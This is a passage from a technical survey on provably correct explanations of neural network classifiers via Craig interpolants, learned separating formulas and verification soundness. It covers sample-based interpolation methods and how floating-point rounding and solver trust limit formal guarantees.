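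The tool can also learn rules for much larger models if the user gives up proofs. Gopinath and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to predict when it would confuse cars and trucks. The layer they examined has 263,168 values per image, and they had 497 images. The best rule for correct answers was right about every training image that satisfied it, but only about 67% of the test images that did. For wrong answers, precision fell from 100% to 36%. With so many values and so few images, some thresholds will fit the training data by chance.

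*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the smallest activation patterns that guarantee a class. One algorithm checks all candidates with a verifier such as Marabou. A faster one estimates the pattern by sampling and calls the verifier only at the end. For large models, even this final check is impractical, so the patterns found are plausible but unproved. As with Reduce, checking a whole region of inputs takes the most computation.

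### Layers as steps in time

Kolárik and colleagues include an experiment in their 2026 paper that uses neither learned patterns nor interpolation. They treat the network as a system that changes state in discrete steps. The state is the list of values in the current layer, and each step computes the next layer. As with a program loop, one can then search for an inductive invariant, here a formula Inv(x, ℓ) about the values x in layer ℓ. It has to meet three conditions:

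- Initiation: the sample point satisfies the formula for layer 0.
- Inductiveness: if the values in one layer satisfy the formula, the values computed from them satisfy it in the next.
- Safety: if the values in the output layer satisfy it, class c wins.

For the small network and the sample point (1, 1, 3), this invariant works:

| Layer | Formula |
|---|---|
| 0 | x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≤ 4 and x3 ≥ 3 |
| 1 | h1 ≥ 5 and h2 ≤ 0 |
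| 2 | o1 ≥ 5 and o2 ≤ −5 |

The sample point satisfies the first line. Each line implies the next, because x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3 make h1 at least 5, and together with x2 ≤ 4 they keep h2 at 0. The last line implies o1 ≥ o2. The formula for layer 0 is therefore an ordinary explanation over the input features, here an interval explanation, and the formula for layer 1 is an interpolant between the two halves of the network. An invariant thus contains one interpolant per layer, each implying the next. It resembles McMillan's chain from pixels to units to output, except that its implications are proved rather than probabilistic.

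The search program guesses formulas from templates with blanks for the numbers, such as "in layer _, unit i is at most _" or "in every layer, unit i is at least _". It keeps the guesses that pass the first two conditions and joins them with "and". If the result also meets the third condition, it is an explanation. Kolárik and colleagues see the main benefit as letting the user control the form of the explanation by choosing the templates. The templates they list bound single units, so their invariants are boxes in every layer and can fail where a proof needs a relation between units.

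They ran the search on the two medical datasets, once with the full network and once with every unit fixed in its state at the sample point. With the full network, the search mostly timed out. With fixed units, it solved many of the same problems, although the explanation then also needs the constraints on the units' states. The search timed out on all the image datasets. They present this as a proof of concept and don't claim that it competes with their main method.

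Invariants are also likely to help less with networks than with programs. A loop invariant covers any number of passes through the same code, whereas a feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. Unit 3 of the second layer has no particular connection to unit 3 of the fifth, so few informative bounds will hold in every layer, and almost every layer will need its own formula. Networks that apply the same weights repeatedly would be a more natural test of invariants.

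### Hidden variables with names

All these methods produce conditions on units that have no assigned meaning. One remedy is to use a network whose hidden variables have a meaning by design. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical parts of training images. The network scores how strongly each prototype appears and computes the class from a weighted sum of these scores.

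In their example, a network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. One image has prototype scores of 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, where the 8 is the score for a royal penguin's beak. Its class scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as royal. Explanations of such networks' decisions usually list the strongest prototypes, which here means the royal beak. But the same explanation fits an image with prototype scores of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, which the network classifies as emperor, with class scores of 137 for emperor and 115 for royal.

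Soria and colleagues therefore require an explanation to imply the class. Theirs is in effect an interval explanation, with ranges for the prototype scores instead of the input features. In the example, it is enough that the first three scores are at most 1, 3 and 1, the fourth is at least 8, and the fifth is not negative. The class scores then differ by at least 38 in favour of the royal penguin. The exact condition is a slanted inequality. If a1 to a5 are the prototype scores, the network predicts a royal penguin whenever

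10a4 + 15a5 > 10a1 + 10a2 + 2a3.

They compute the ranges without a solver. The distances between the prototypes are known, so by the triangle inequality, the distance from a part of the image to one prototype limits its distance to all the others. The guarantee is proved only for the second half of the network, so it doesn't establish that a prototype really shows a beak. Soria and colleagues added the names in the example as labels for the reader.

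In ordinary image classifiers, one can look for directions in a hidden layer that correspond to concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) obtains these directions by passing short captions through CLIP's text encoder and mapping the result into the layer of the classifier to be explained. An explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the method erases all the others from the image's representation. The concept "harbour" alone was sufficient for some images of ships, as was "forest" for some images of deer. Such explanations can reveal that a classifier relies on the background.

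This method works on networks such as ResNet18 and VGG19, far larger than those that solvers have explained through interpolation, but it guarantees much less. A full check would have to try every combination of the erased concepts, and each added concept doubles the number of combinations. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to a single run of the network by assuming that restoring a concept never turns the prediction away from the original class. They support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it. In practice, erasing one concept can also change the strength of others. Even a complete check would cover only altered versions of one image's representation, whereas a Craig interpolant over the same layer would cover every input whose hidden values satisfy it.

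## Can a separating formula be learned from sample points?

An interpolant separates two regions, much as a classifier separates two groups of points. Sharma, Nori and Aiken (2012), in *Interpolants as Classifiers*, used this parallel to compute interpolants by machine learning. Their program samples points from A and B and fits a formula that separates the samples. A solver then checks whether the formula also separates all of A from all of B. If it does, the formula is a proved Craig interpolant. McMillan's Bayesian interpolants also come from data, but no solver checks them.

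### Guessing and checking

The program fits its formula with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard learning method that finds the line, or the plane in higher dimensions, with the widest gap to the samples on either side. Any parallel line inside the gap also separates the samples. The one that touches A's samples gives the strongest formula, and Sharma and colleagues used it in their experiments.

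Often no single line separates all the samples of A from those of B, so the program picks one sample of B that the formula does not yet exclude, separates it from all of A's samples, and adds the resulting inequality with "and". It repeats this until the formula excludes every sample of B. Some problems need "or" instead, and for these Sharma and colleagues swap the roles of A and B and negate the result.

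The whole loop works like this:

1. Ask a solver for some points of A and some of B, and keep only the values of the variables that A and B share.
2. Fit a formula H that is true for all samples of A and false for all samples of B.
3. Ask the solver for a point of A where H is false. If there is one, add it to A's samples and return to step 2.
4. Ask the solver for a point of B where H is true. If there is one, add it to B's samples and return to step 2.
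5. Return H.

For example, in the small network, let A be the abductive explanation "x1 = 1 and x3 = 3", and let B again describe the network, the domain and the condition that c1 loses. A does not contain x2, so H can use only x1 and x3, and the samples are points in a plane.

In round 1, A's only sample is (1, 3). The solver returns the input (0, 4, 3), which gets class c2, so B's first sample is (0, 3). The two points differ only in x1, and the strongest separating formula is x1 ≥ 1. In step 4, the solver finds the input (2, 4, 0), which satisfies x1 ≥ 1 but also gets c2.

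In round 2, B's samples are (0, 3) and (2, 0). The line for (2, 0) passes through (1, 3) and is perpendicular to the segment between those two points, which gives −x1 + 3x3 ≥ 8. H becomes "x1 ≥ 1 and −x1 + 3x3 ≥ 8". Together these inequalities imply x3 ≥ 3, which guarantees c1 for every x2. The solver finds no more counterexamples, so the loop ends.

The result is sound but covers only 9% of the cube, half as much as the box "x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3" that contains it. If the program had looked for one line that separates both samples of B from (1, 3), it would have found 3x1 + 2x3 ≥ 9, which is also an interpolant and covers 58% of the cube. The two runs use the same samples and number of rounds and differ only in how the program groups the samples.

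Sharma and colleagues tested their prototype on ten programs of 8 to 22 lines, writing out A and B by hand. With up to ten samples on each side, the first guess passed the check every time, in about 0.02 seconds. Starting from one sample on each side, the prototype took up to 12 rounds of guessing and checking. In one case, two samples were enough to find a valid interpolant, 6x < y, but it was useless as a loop invariant. The invariant required was "x < 0 or y > 0".

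### When the loop ends

Sharma and colleagues prove that the output is an interpolant if the loop ends, but they do not prove that it ends. Suppose A is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and B is 1 < x ≤ 2, and the program draws its boundary halfway between the nearest samples. From the samples 1 and 2 it produces the formula x ≤ 1.5. The solver may return 1.5 as a counterexample, the next formula is x ≤ 1.25, and the gap can keep halving forever. If someone stops the loop early, the current formula is correct for the samples seen so far but may be wrong for other inputs, so as an explanation of one class it could cover inputs of another.

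The method was not designed to explain classifiers, but when A is a single sample point s, the loop provably ends, at least in exact arithmetic. Suppose it starts with one sample of B and always uses the strongest line. Each inequality then has s on its boundary and excludes one counterexample b. Any later counterexample satisfies that inequality, so its direction from s is at least 90 degrees from that of b. In n dimensions, at most 2n directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart. For the 13 features of the heart-attack data, the loop therefore ends after at most 26 counterexamples, whereas deletion needs 13 checks to find an abductive explanation.

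The program could also draw each line halfway between s and the counterexample. The explanation is then the set of inputs at least as close to s as to any counterexample. This set leaves some room around s in every direction, which a Farkas interpolant does not. If s is not on the edge of its class, this version also terminates, because the counterexamples are at least some minimum distance apart and only finitely many fit in a bounded feature space. That number can be enormous in high dimensions.

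Neither bound limits how long a round takes. In step 4, the solver must search a whole region for an input of another class, the same kind of search that made Reduce slow.

### Regions as samples

In *Beautiful Interpolants*, Albarghouthi and McMillan (2013) found the SVM approach highly sensitive to the choice of samples. In their experience, it often diverged as the samples moved ever closer to the edge of a region. Their program, CSMT, therefore uses whole regions as samples. When the solver returns a point of A or B, CSMT records which of the formula's inequalities hold there, then takes the region of all points where exactly the same ones hold. A formula has only finitely many such regions, and each is convex.

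CSMT also tries to cover many regions with one inequality, following a heuristic familiar from mathematics that a simple proof of a special case is more likely to generalize than a complicated one. To find the inequality, it treats the coefficients and the threshold as unknowns, together with a set of Farkas weights for each region. The weights must form a proof that the inequality follows from each region of A in the group and contradicts each region of B. These requirements are all linear, so a linear-programming solver can find the inequality and its proof together, or establish that no single inequality works, in which case CSMT splits the group.

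In their example, both formulas describe staircases:

- A: "x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 3", or "1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2", or "2 ≤ x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 1"
- B: "x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 3", or "x ≥ 3 and 2 ≤ y ≤ 3"

CSMT might start with the middle step of A and the first part of B, and separate them with y ≤ 2.5. The solver returns the point (1, 3), which is in A but violates this inequality. CSMT adds the first step of A, groups it with the middle one, and finds x + y ≤ 4. This inequality also holds for the third step and excludes all of B, so the loop ends after two rounds without sampling every region. MathSAT, a solver that derives its interpolant from a proof, returned a formula with eight inequalities that follows the outline of the steps. MathSAT's formula grows as more steps are added to the staircases, while CSMT's stays the same.

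CSMT always terminates, because there are finitely many regions and it never re-forms a group it has split. If someone stops it early, the latest complete guess is correct on every region sampled by then, but it may be wrong on the others. It may also use more inequalities than necessary. Finding the smallest number is NP-complete, and Albarghouthi and McMillan settle for a reasonably simple formula.

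On 30 small programs that need numerical loop invariants, a verifier using CSMT solved each one within a minute, while four rival configurations solved between 17 and 21. The programs were chosen because they need such invariants, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary code. For 12 passes through a loop in a program from a verification competition, a proof-based interpolant contained 447 operators and variables and CSMT's contained 2, but CSMT took 7 seconds and the proof-based tool took half a second. On another family of formulas, with an exponential number of cases and a very simple interpolant, the solver Z3 took 160 seconds to find a contradiction that CSMT found in 1.4 seconds.

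For a ReLU network, each region of B would be a set of inputs that share an activation pattern and that the network assigns to another class. In the small network, h2 has to be on for class c2, so the first counterexample already represents every c2 input, and one round is enough. A larger network can have exponentially many such regions, so the proof of termination does not guarantee a practical running time. If A is a single sample point, CSMT joins one inequality per group of B's regions with "and", so the explanation is convex, as most of the proof-based ones are. But it might be much shorter than the 209 inequalities of a proof-based digit explanation, because its length depends on how many groups CSMT needs to separate the point from the other classes.

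### Curved boundaries

Straight lines suit linear arithmetic, but one curve can sometimes replace many lines. On a number line, no single threshold separates the point 0 from the points −1 and 1. If we add x² as a second coordinate, the points become (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and the straight line x² = 0.5 separates them. *NIL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies this standard SVM technique to interpolation. The user chooses a maximum degree m, and the SVM looks for a separating plane in the space whose coordinates are all products of variables up to that degree. In the original variables, this plane corresponds to a single polynomial inequality. The rest of the loop stays the same.

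One of their examples goes beyond polynomials. A is y ≥ x², and B is y ≤ 0.8 − cos x. NIL returned

15x² < 4 + 20y.

A implies this because 20y is at least 20x². B contradicts it because 1 − cos x is at most x²/2, so 4 + 20y is at most 10x². An earlier method by Gao and Zufferey requires bounded ranges for both variables. Its interpolant for the same problem is a union of four pieces with horizontal and vertical edges.

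NIL's guarantees depend on the variant:

- The basic loop ends if both regions are bounded and some polynomial of degree m separates them with a positive margin, which means that a gap remains between them in the space of products. Its output is then an exact interpolant.
- A second variant ignores errors within a chosen tolerance δ of the boundary. It ends for any two bounded regions, even if they touch, but the formula may be wrong within that tolerance.
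- A third variant halves δ and doubles the size of the search area from round to round. If an interpolant exists, every point inside A or B is eventually on the correct side and stays there. Nobody can tell from an intermediate formula which points have reached that stage, so stopping early gives no guarantee for any particular input.

A sample point in a bounded feature space meets the first condition at degree 2 if it is not on the edge of its class. A small enough ball around the point lies inside the class, and a quadratic inequality describes a ball. Separating one point from a whole region can disrupt the training of an SVM, because almost all the samples come from the region. Chen and colleagues included such a problem in their tests and solved it by giving the lone sample more weight.

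NIL solved all of the 20 test problems except one, separating sin x ≥ 0.6 from sin x ≤ 0.4. That problem has no polynomial interpolant, because the two regions alternate infinitely often and a polynomial can change sign only finitely many times. The slow step is the check, which uses quantifier elimination and can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables. One problem with three shared variables took more than an hour. A network's hidden units would also count as variables, so even the heart-attack network, with 50 hidden units, is far beyond what this implementation can handle.

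*Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation over Unbounded Domains by Separating Semialgebraic Sets* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Lin and colleagues' successor to NIL, which combines NIL's loop with deep learning to produce "neural interpolants". An interpolant that is itself a neural network might help a verifier, but it would do little to explain the original network to a person. Wu and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues' method still relies on quantifier elimination.

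Wu and colleagues' own method uses no samples. It looks for a polynomial and a certificate, built from sums of squares, that the polynomial is positive on A and negative on B. A numerical optimiser can search for the polynomial and the certificate together. Earlier work had shown that a separating polynomial exists when the regions are closed, bounded, disjoint and described by polynomials. Unbounded regions may have no separating polynomial, but Wu and colleagues show that adding a term with the square root of 1 + ‖x‖² is enough if the regions also stay apart at infinity. Classifiers usually have bounded features, so the older result covers them if polynomials describe their regions.

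### Smooth activations

None of these interpolation methods was tested on a trained classifier. Most of their test problems come from verifying programs and physical systems, so what follows describes untested possibilities.

A sigmoid unit computes 1/(1 + e^(−z)) from its weighted sum z, and linear arithmetic cannot express this function exactly. Sampling and fitting need only the function's values, which can be obtained by running the network. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a program that sets x = 4 sin² z and y = 4 cos² z. They sampled values of z, recorded x and y, and used the SVM to find x + y = 4.

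Checking the formula then becomes the hard part. In the sine example, a prover needs the identity sin² z + cos² z = 1, but no such identity is enough for a sigmoid network. NIL's exact check extends only to certain functions, such as exponentials and logarithms of one variable, while a sigmoid unit applies the exponential to a sum of many features. One could instead enclose the sigmoid between linear bounds, as Kolárik and colleagues suggest for proof-based explanations. The solver might then return a counterexample that the real network classifies correctly. Running the network on it would reveal the error, and the program could tighten the bounds and check again.

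The solver in this loop only has to find counterexamples or reliably report that none exist. Unlike in proof-based interpolation, it doesn't have to produce a proof from which a formula can be read. A specialised network verifier such as Marabou could therefore do the checking, which might help with the depth problem that slowed the general-purpose solver.

### Choosing the shape of the formula

Learning an interpolant lets the user choose the formula's form in advance, which proof-based interpolation hardly allows. A single quadratic inequality in 13 features has at most 105 coefficients, including the constant, while the 51 linear inequalities from a proof can have 663, excluding constants. Few people could read either formula, but the user could make the learned one simpler by restricting the search to two features or to whole-number coefficients.

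Neider and Ghosh (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, learn formulas from examples for trained models, though without a proof. Their program, pacX, takes a grammar of permitted formulas and uses a synthesis tool to search it for one that fits all the examples so far. The user also chooses a region of inputs, called the query, in which the formula should hold for exactly the inputs that get class c. A space explanation, by contrast, may leave some of those inputs out.

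pacX replaces the solver's check with random tests. In round i, it draws

(i · ln 2 − ln δ) / ε

inputs, rounded up, and compares the formula with the model on each. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 369 inputs in the first round and 993 in the tenth. If the formula passes, pacX returns it, and otherwise the errors become new examples. A formula that is wrong for at least a share ε of inputs passes round i with a probability of at most δ/2^i. Over all rounds these probabilities add up to less than δ. So with 95% confidence, the returned formula is wrong for less than 1% of inputs drawn from the same distribution. If someone stops pacX before a formula passes, this guarantee does not apply.

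The error rate counts inputs outside the query as correct. If the query contains less than 1% of the distribution, every formula meets the 1% limit, even one that is wrong on every input in the query. The tests should therefore draw their inputs only from the query.

pacX may run forever if no formula in the grammar is accurate enough. Neider and Ghosh prove that it ends if the grammar allows only finitely many different formulas, because every counterexample eliminates at least one of them. They checked the method on a decision tree and report small, readable formulas for neural networks. Since pacX only runs the model, it would work just as well with smooth activations.

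A solver could replace the random tests, with the grammar kept as it is. The argument for termination would still hold, and the result would be a proved explanation in a form the user chose. With a single sample point as A, however, nothing would steer the synthesis tool toward a formula that covers more than that point. One remedy would be to let A list many inputs of the same class, joined by "or", so that the formula has to cover them all.

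### Trees and controllers

A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, adds up the outputs of many decision trees. If each tree only compares single features with thresholds, linear arithmetic describes the ensemble exactly, and the regions that CSMT would sample are boxes. Both proof-based interpolation and CSMT should therefore apply without approximation. It is an open question whether the formulas would be shorter than a list of boxes, since slanted boundaries have to cut across the model's stepped edges.

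For a controller, an interpolant could serve as a safety condition instead of an explanation. One of Chen and colleagues' test problems describes a car whose speed changes in steps according to engine force and air resistance. A is the condition that the speed is below 49.61 before a step, together with the formula for the next speed. B is the condition that the next speed is at least 49.61. NIL's interpolant is that the next speed is below 49.5, so a car that starts below 49.61 can never reach that speed. The car follows a fixed rule. If a trained network chose the engine force, A would have to include the network, and the check would again become the hard part.

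## What exactly is guaranteed?

A space explanation comes with a proof that the network, as formula B describes it, assigns class c to every input in the feature space that satisfies the explanation's formula. In their survey, Kolárik and colleagues therefore call such explanations provably correct "w.r.t. a formal specification of the model". The proof does not directly cover real patients or images, or the program running on a computer, which are what users usually care about.

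### Inputs inside and outside the formula

The formula is a sufficient condition, so an input that violates it may still get the same class. In the small network, x1 + x3 ≥ 4 guarantees c1, but the network also assigns c1 to 82% of the inputs that violate this condition. Finding out what would change the class requires a contrastive explanation, which is a set of features that can change the class when their values change together. At the sample point (1, 1, 3), any two features form such a set.

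The proof is also valid when the network misclassifies the sample point. It then guarantees that the network assigns the same class to every other input the interpolant covers. Developers could use this to find groups of inputs that share an error, and Labbaf and colleagues list finding the reasons for such clusters as future work.

The proof also doesn't distinguish inputs that occur in practice from inputs that never will. Kolárik and colleagues treat every feature as continuous, so an explanation of the heart-attack network can cover a patient with 1.5 major blood vessels. They also give every feature a finite range, because a network behaves unpredictably far outside its training data. If the range for age ends at 77, no explanation covers an 80-year-old.

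For images, almost the entire feature space consists of noise. A handwritten digit has a large black background. If we choose every pixel's brightness at random, the chance that 400 given background pixels all stay below a tenth of full brightness is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. An explanation must still exclude every noise image that the network puts in another class, which can make it narrower than any real use requires.

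For example, suppose that in the small network's real inputs, x2 never exceeds x1 + x3. The network then assigns every real input to class c1, but an explanation over the whole cube still has to exclude the corner that belongs to c2. One remedy is to add x2 ≤ x1 + x3 to the domain constraints in B. This makes B unsatisfiable, so the explanation needs no conditions, but its guarantee holds only for inputs that satisfy the added constraint. The remedy works for known linear relations between features, but nobody has a set of linear inequalities that describes which images look like handwriting.

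### Exact and rounded arithmetic

B describes a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Deployed networks almost always use floating-point numbers, which have limited significant digits, so the computer rounds the result of each operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when calculated from left to right. The 64-bit format gives the correct answer, 1, and so does the 32-bit format if the two large numbers cancel first.

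Suppose the small network runs on a computer that keeps three significant digits. For the input (2.01, 3.02, 0.0045), exact arithmetic gives h1 = 4.0245 and 4h2 = 4.022, so the class is c1. The computer rounds h1 to 4.02 and h2 from 1.0055 to 1.01, which makes 4h2 equal to 4.04 and changes the class to c2. The weak interpolant 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0 covers this input, so its guarantee fails on this computer. The strong interpolant, which has a threshold of 17, excludes the input.

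Real verifiers have the same problem. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that refute a verifier's claims about a pretrained network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One of these networks classified 98% of test digits correctly at one precision and almost none at another. Each of the eight verifiers tested in the paper missed at least two of the four kinds of manipulation.

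Szász and colleagues point out that using exact arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this, because the proof is then about the exact network rather than the deployed one. The same objection applies to interpolants, because solvers for linear real arithmetic calculate with exact fractions. However, none of these demonstrations involved an interpolant.

How much rounding matters depends on where the network comes from. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a program that certifies that a network's class stays the same within a given distance of an input. On three ordinarily trained image networks, a search at the usual distances found no test image whose certificate was false because of rounding. It found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less. Murray then altered the weights to amplify rounding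 errors, which reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the altered networks, the search refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates at the usual distances. For an ordinary network, rounding is probably a problem only for inputs very close to a class boundary. If the weights come from someone untrustworthy, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic offers little protection.

### Accounting for rounding

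The most direct solution is to describe the rounded operations in the formula. SMT solvers support a theory of floating-point numbers, but Kolárik and colleagues write that sound solving and interpolation are much harder in that theory. For example, Farkas' lemma relies on adding inequalities exactly, but rounded sums change with the order of addition.

Other researchers check the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 test programs for this purpose, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. According to Murray, a related benchmark includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, but verifiers solve few of its problems. The heart-attack network has only about 800 parameters, so one could perhaps compute its interpolant in exact arithmetic and then check the formula against the floating-point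 code.

A safety margin takes much less computation. The usual version of the certificates that Murray studied requires the winning class to lead by more than the lead could shrink within the chosen distance. Murray's version requires the lead to exceed that amount plus a bound on the rounding errors. The bound can come from a worst-case calculation, or be tightened by measurements from a 64-bit run of the network. These are the shares of test inputs that received a certificate for 32-bit networks:

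| Data | Exact arithmetic | Worst-case bound | Bound with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| colour images (CIFAR10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The margin only slightly reduces the number of inputs certified, except on the colour images, where the bound is larger because the inputs have so many dimensions. With 64-bit arithmetic it made no difference on any of the networks, but with 16-bit arithmetic the method certified no inputs.

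The same idea should work for interpolation. In the small network, we can replace o1 < o2 in B with o1 < o2 + 0.3. Every interpolant then covers only inputs where o1 exceeds o2 by at least 0.3. On the three-digit computer, rounding changes the difference h1 − 4h2 by less than 0.15, so it cannot reverse the order of the outputs on these inputs. The largest possible explanation shrinks by only about 0.25% of the cube. For a real network, we would have to bound the rounding errors over the whole feature space, and the outputs at the sample point would have to differ by more than the margin. The published interpolation experiments use exact arithmetic, so the effect of such a margin on explanations of trained networks is unknown.

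Some verifiers instead calculate a lower and an upper bound for every unit and round each bound outward, so the exact result always lies between them. Szász and colleagues prove that the deployed network's result may fall outside these bounds unless the verifier adds the numbers in a suitable order, such as the one the deployed program uses. Graphics processors often vary this order, even between runs.

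Outward rounding can also discard most of what a verifier could otherwise prove. Murray tested one such verifier, GPUPoly, on five image networks. Even though Murray deliberately undercounted its 32-bit rounding errors, GPUPoly kept only 1.3% to 70% of the accuracy it could verify in exact arithmetic on four of the networks, and 99.6% on the fifth.

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. It stores numbers as scaled integers, so the order of additions doesn't matter as long as the numbers stay within range. A verifier can then use a known bound on the rounding error, but the guarantee applies to the network after it has been converted to fixed-point arithmetic.

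### Checking the solver's answer

The guarantee also depends on the solver, a large program that may contain errors. Szász and colleagues warn that the solvers used by some verifiers may rely on heuristics that break soundness. A user can check an interpolant without trusting the solver that produced it. Substituting the sample point's values into the interpolant checks that A implies it, and reading its variables shows whether it uses only input features. Checking the remaining condition, that the interpolant contradicts B, requires another solver, such as Z3 or cvc5, so a mistake would go unnoticed only if both solvers made it.

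This last check can take longer than computing the interpolant, because its solver must rule out every other class throughout a region, whereas the solver that computed the interpolant could work with fixed inputs. Reduce performs the same kind of check, and on the digit explanations it timed out for every algorithm except the one that returned only the sample point.

A proof certificate avoids the second search. The first solver records its proof, and a much simpler program checks each step. For an arithmetic step, the program only recomputes the weighted sum of the inequalities, and the part of that sum from B's inequalities is enough to certify a Farkas interpolant. The program must also check every resolution step, and the proof may be too long to store if it covers very many combinations of ReLU states.

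Neither kind of check can detect that B describes the wrong network. Tobler and colleagues had formally verified the certifier that Murray refuted, and it calculated exactly. It still issued false certificates because its proof of soundness assumed a network without rounding. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory behind Murray's replacement, but the replacement itself is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that nobody has formally verified. Murray tested its exact-arithmetic part by confirming that it reproduced the verified certifier's results. A comparable test for interpolation would run the deployed network on many inputs and compare its outputs with those that B implies. This could reveal a misplaced weight or a missing layer, but it would not prove that the encoding is right.

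### Does a proof reveal the reason?

Labbaf and colleagues claim more than soundness. They write that the proof "captures a reason why the given input cannot change classification", and that the relationships between features are meaningful because they come from a proof. The first claim is true if "a reason" means a sufficient condition. But people who ask for the reason behind a decision usually want to know about the network, and a proof also depends on the solver's choices. In the small network, for example, the three proofs that each leave out a different feature give three interpolants, none of which contains another.

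The solver's path sometimes has less effect on the explanation. In the neuron-activation study, 98% of the strong explanations were equivalent whether or not the solver's search was guided, though both runs used the same solver.

A formula can contain irrelevant conditions even if the solver returns it every time. For the heart-attack network, for example, irreducible reduction removed about 47 irrelevant inequalities from the average strong explanation. It left four, but deleting inequalities in a different order can leave a different set.

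The best defence of interpolants is that each one is a valid sufficient reason, and that a decision can have several. Labbaf and colleagues note that space explanations can be merged. If two formulas each guarantee c1, then so does joining them with "or". Merging the strong interpolants from the three proofs in the small network gives

6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 21 or 5x3 − 4x2 ≥ 11 or 6x1 − 4x2 ≥ 2.

This covers 71% of the cube, while the largest of the three alone covers 58%. Merging the weak interpolants from the same proofs raises the coverage to 87%, close to the 91% that belongs to c1.

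Merging thus makes the result depend less on any single proof. If one could merge every possible explanation, the solver's choices would no longer affect the result, but the result would be the class region itself, which for a real network is too complicated to read. Merged formulas are also harder to process, because Reduce works on conditions joined by "and", and the methods for finding a longest line or a representative image rely on convex regions, which a union usually is not. The defence therefore justifies calling an interpolant one reason for the decision, but not the only one.

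Some requirements on explanations hold whichever proof the solver finds. If changing one feature alone can change the class, every explanation that covers the sample point must restrict that feature. More generally, every such explanation must restrict at least one feature from each contrastive set. In the small network, every explanation of the sample point must therefore restrict at least two of the three features.
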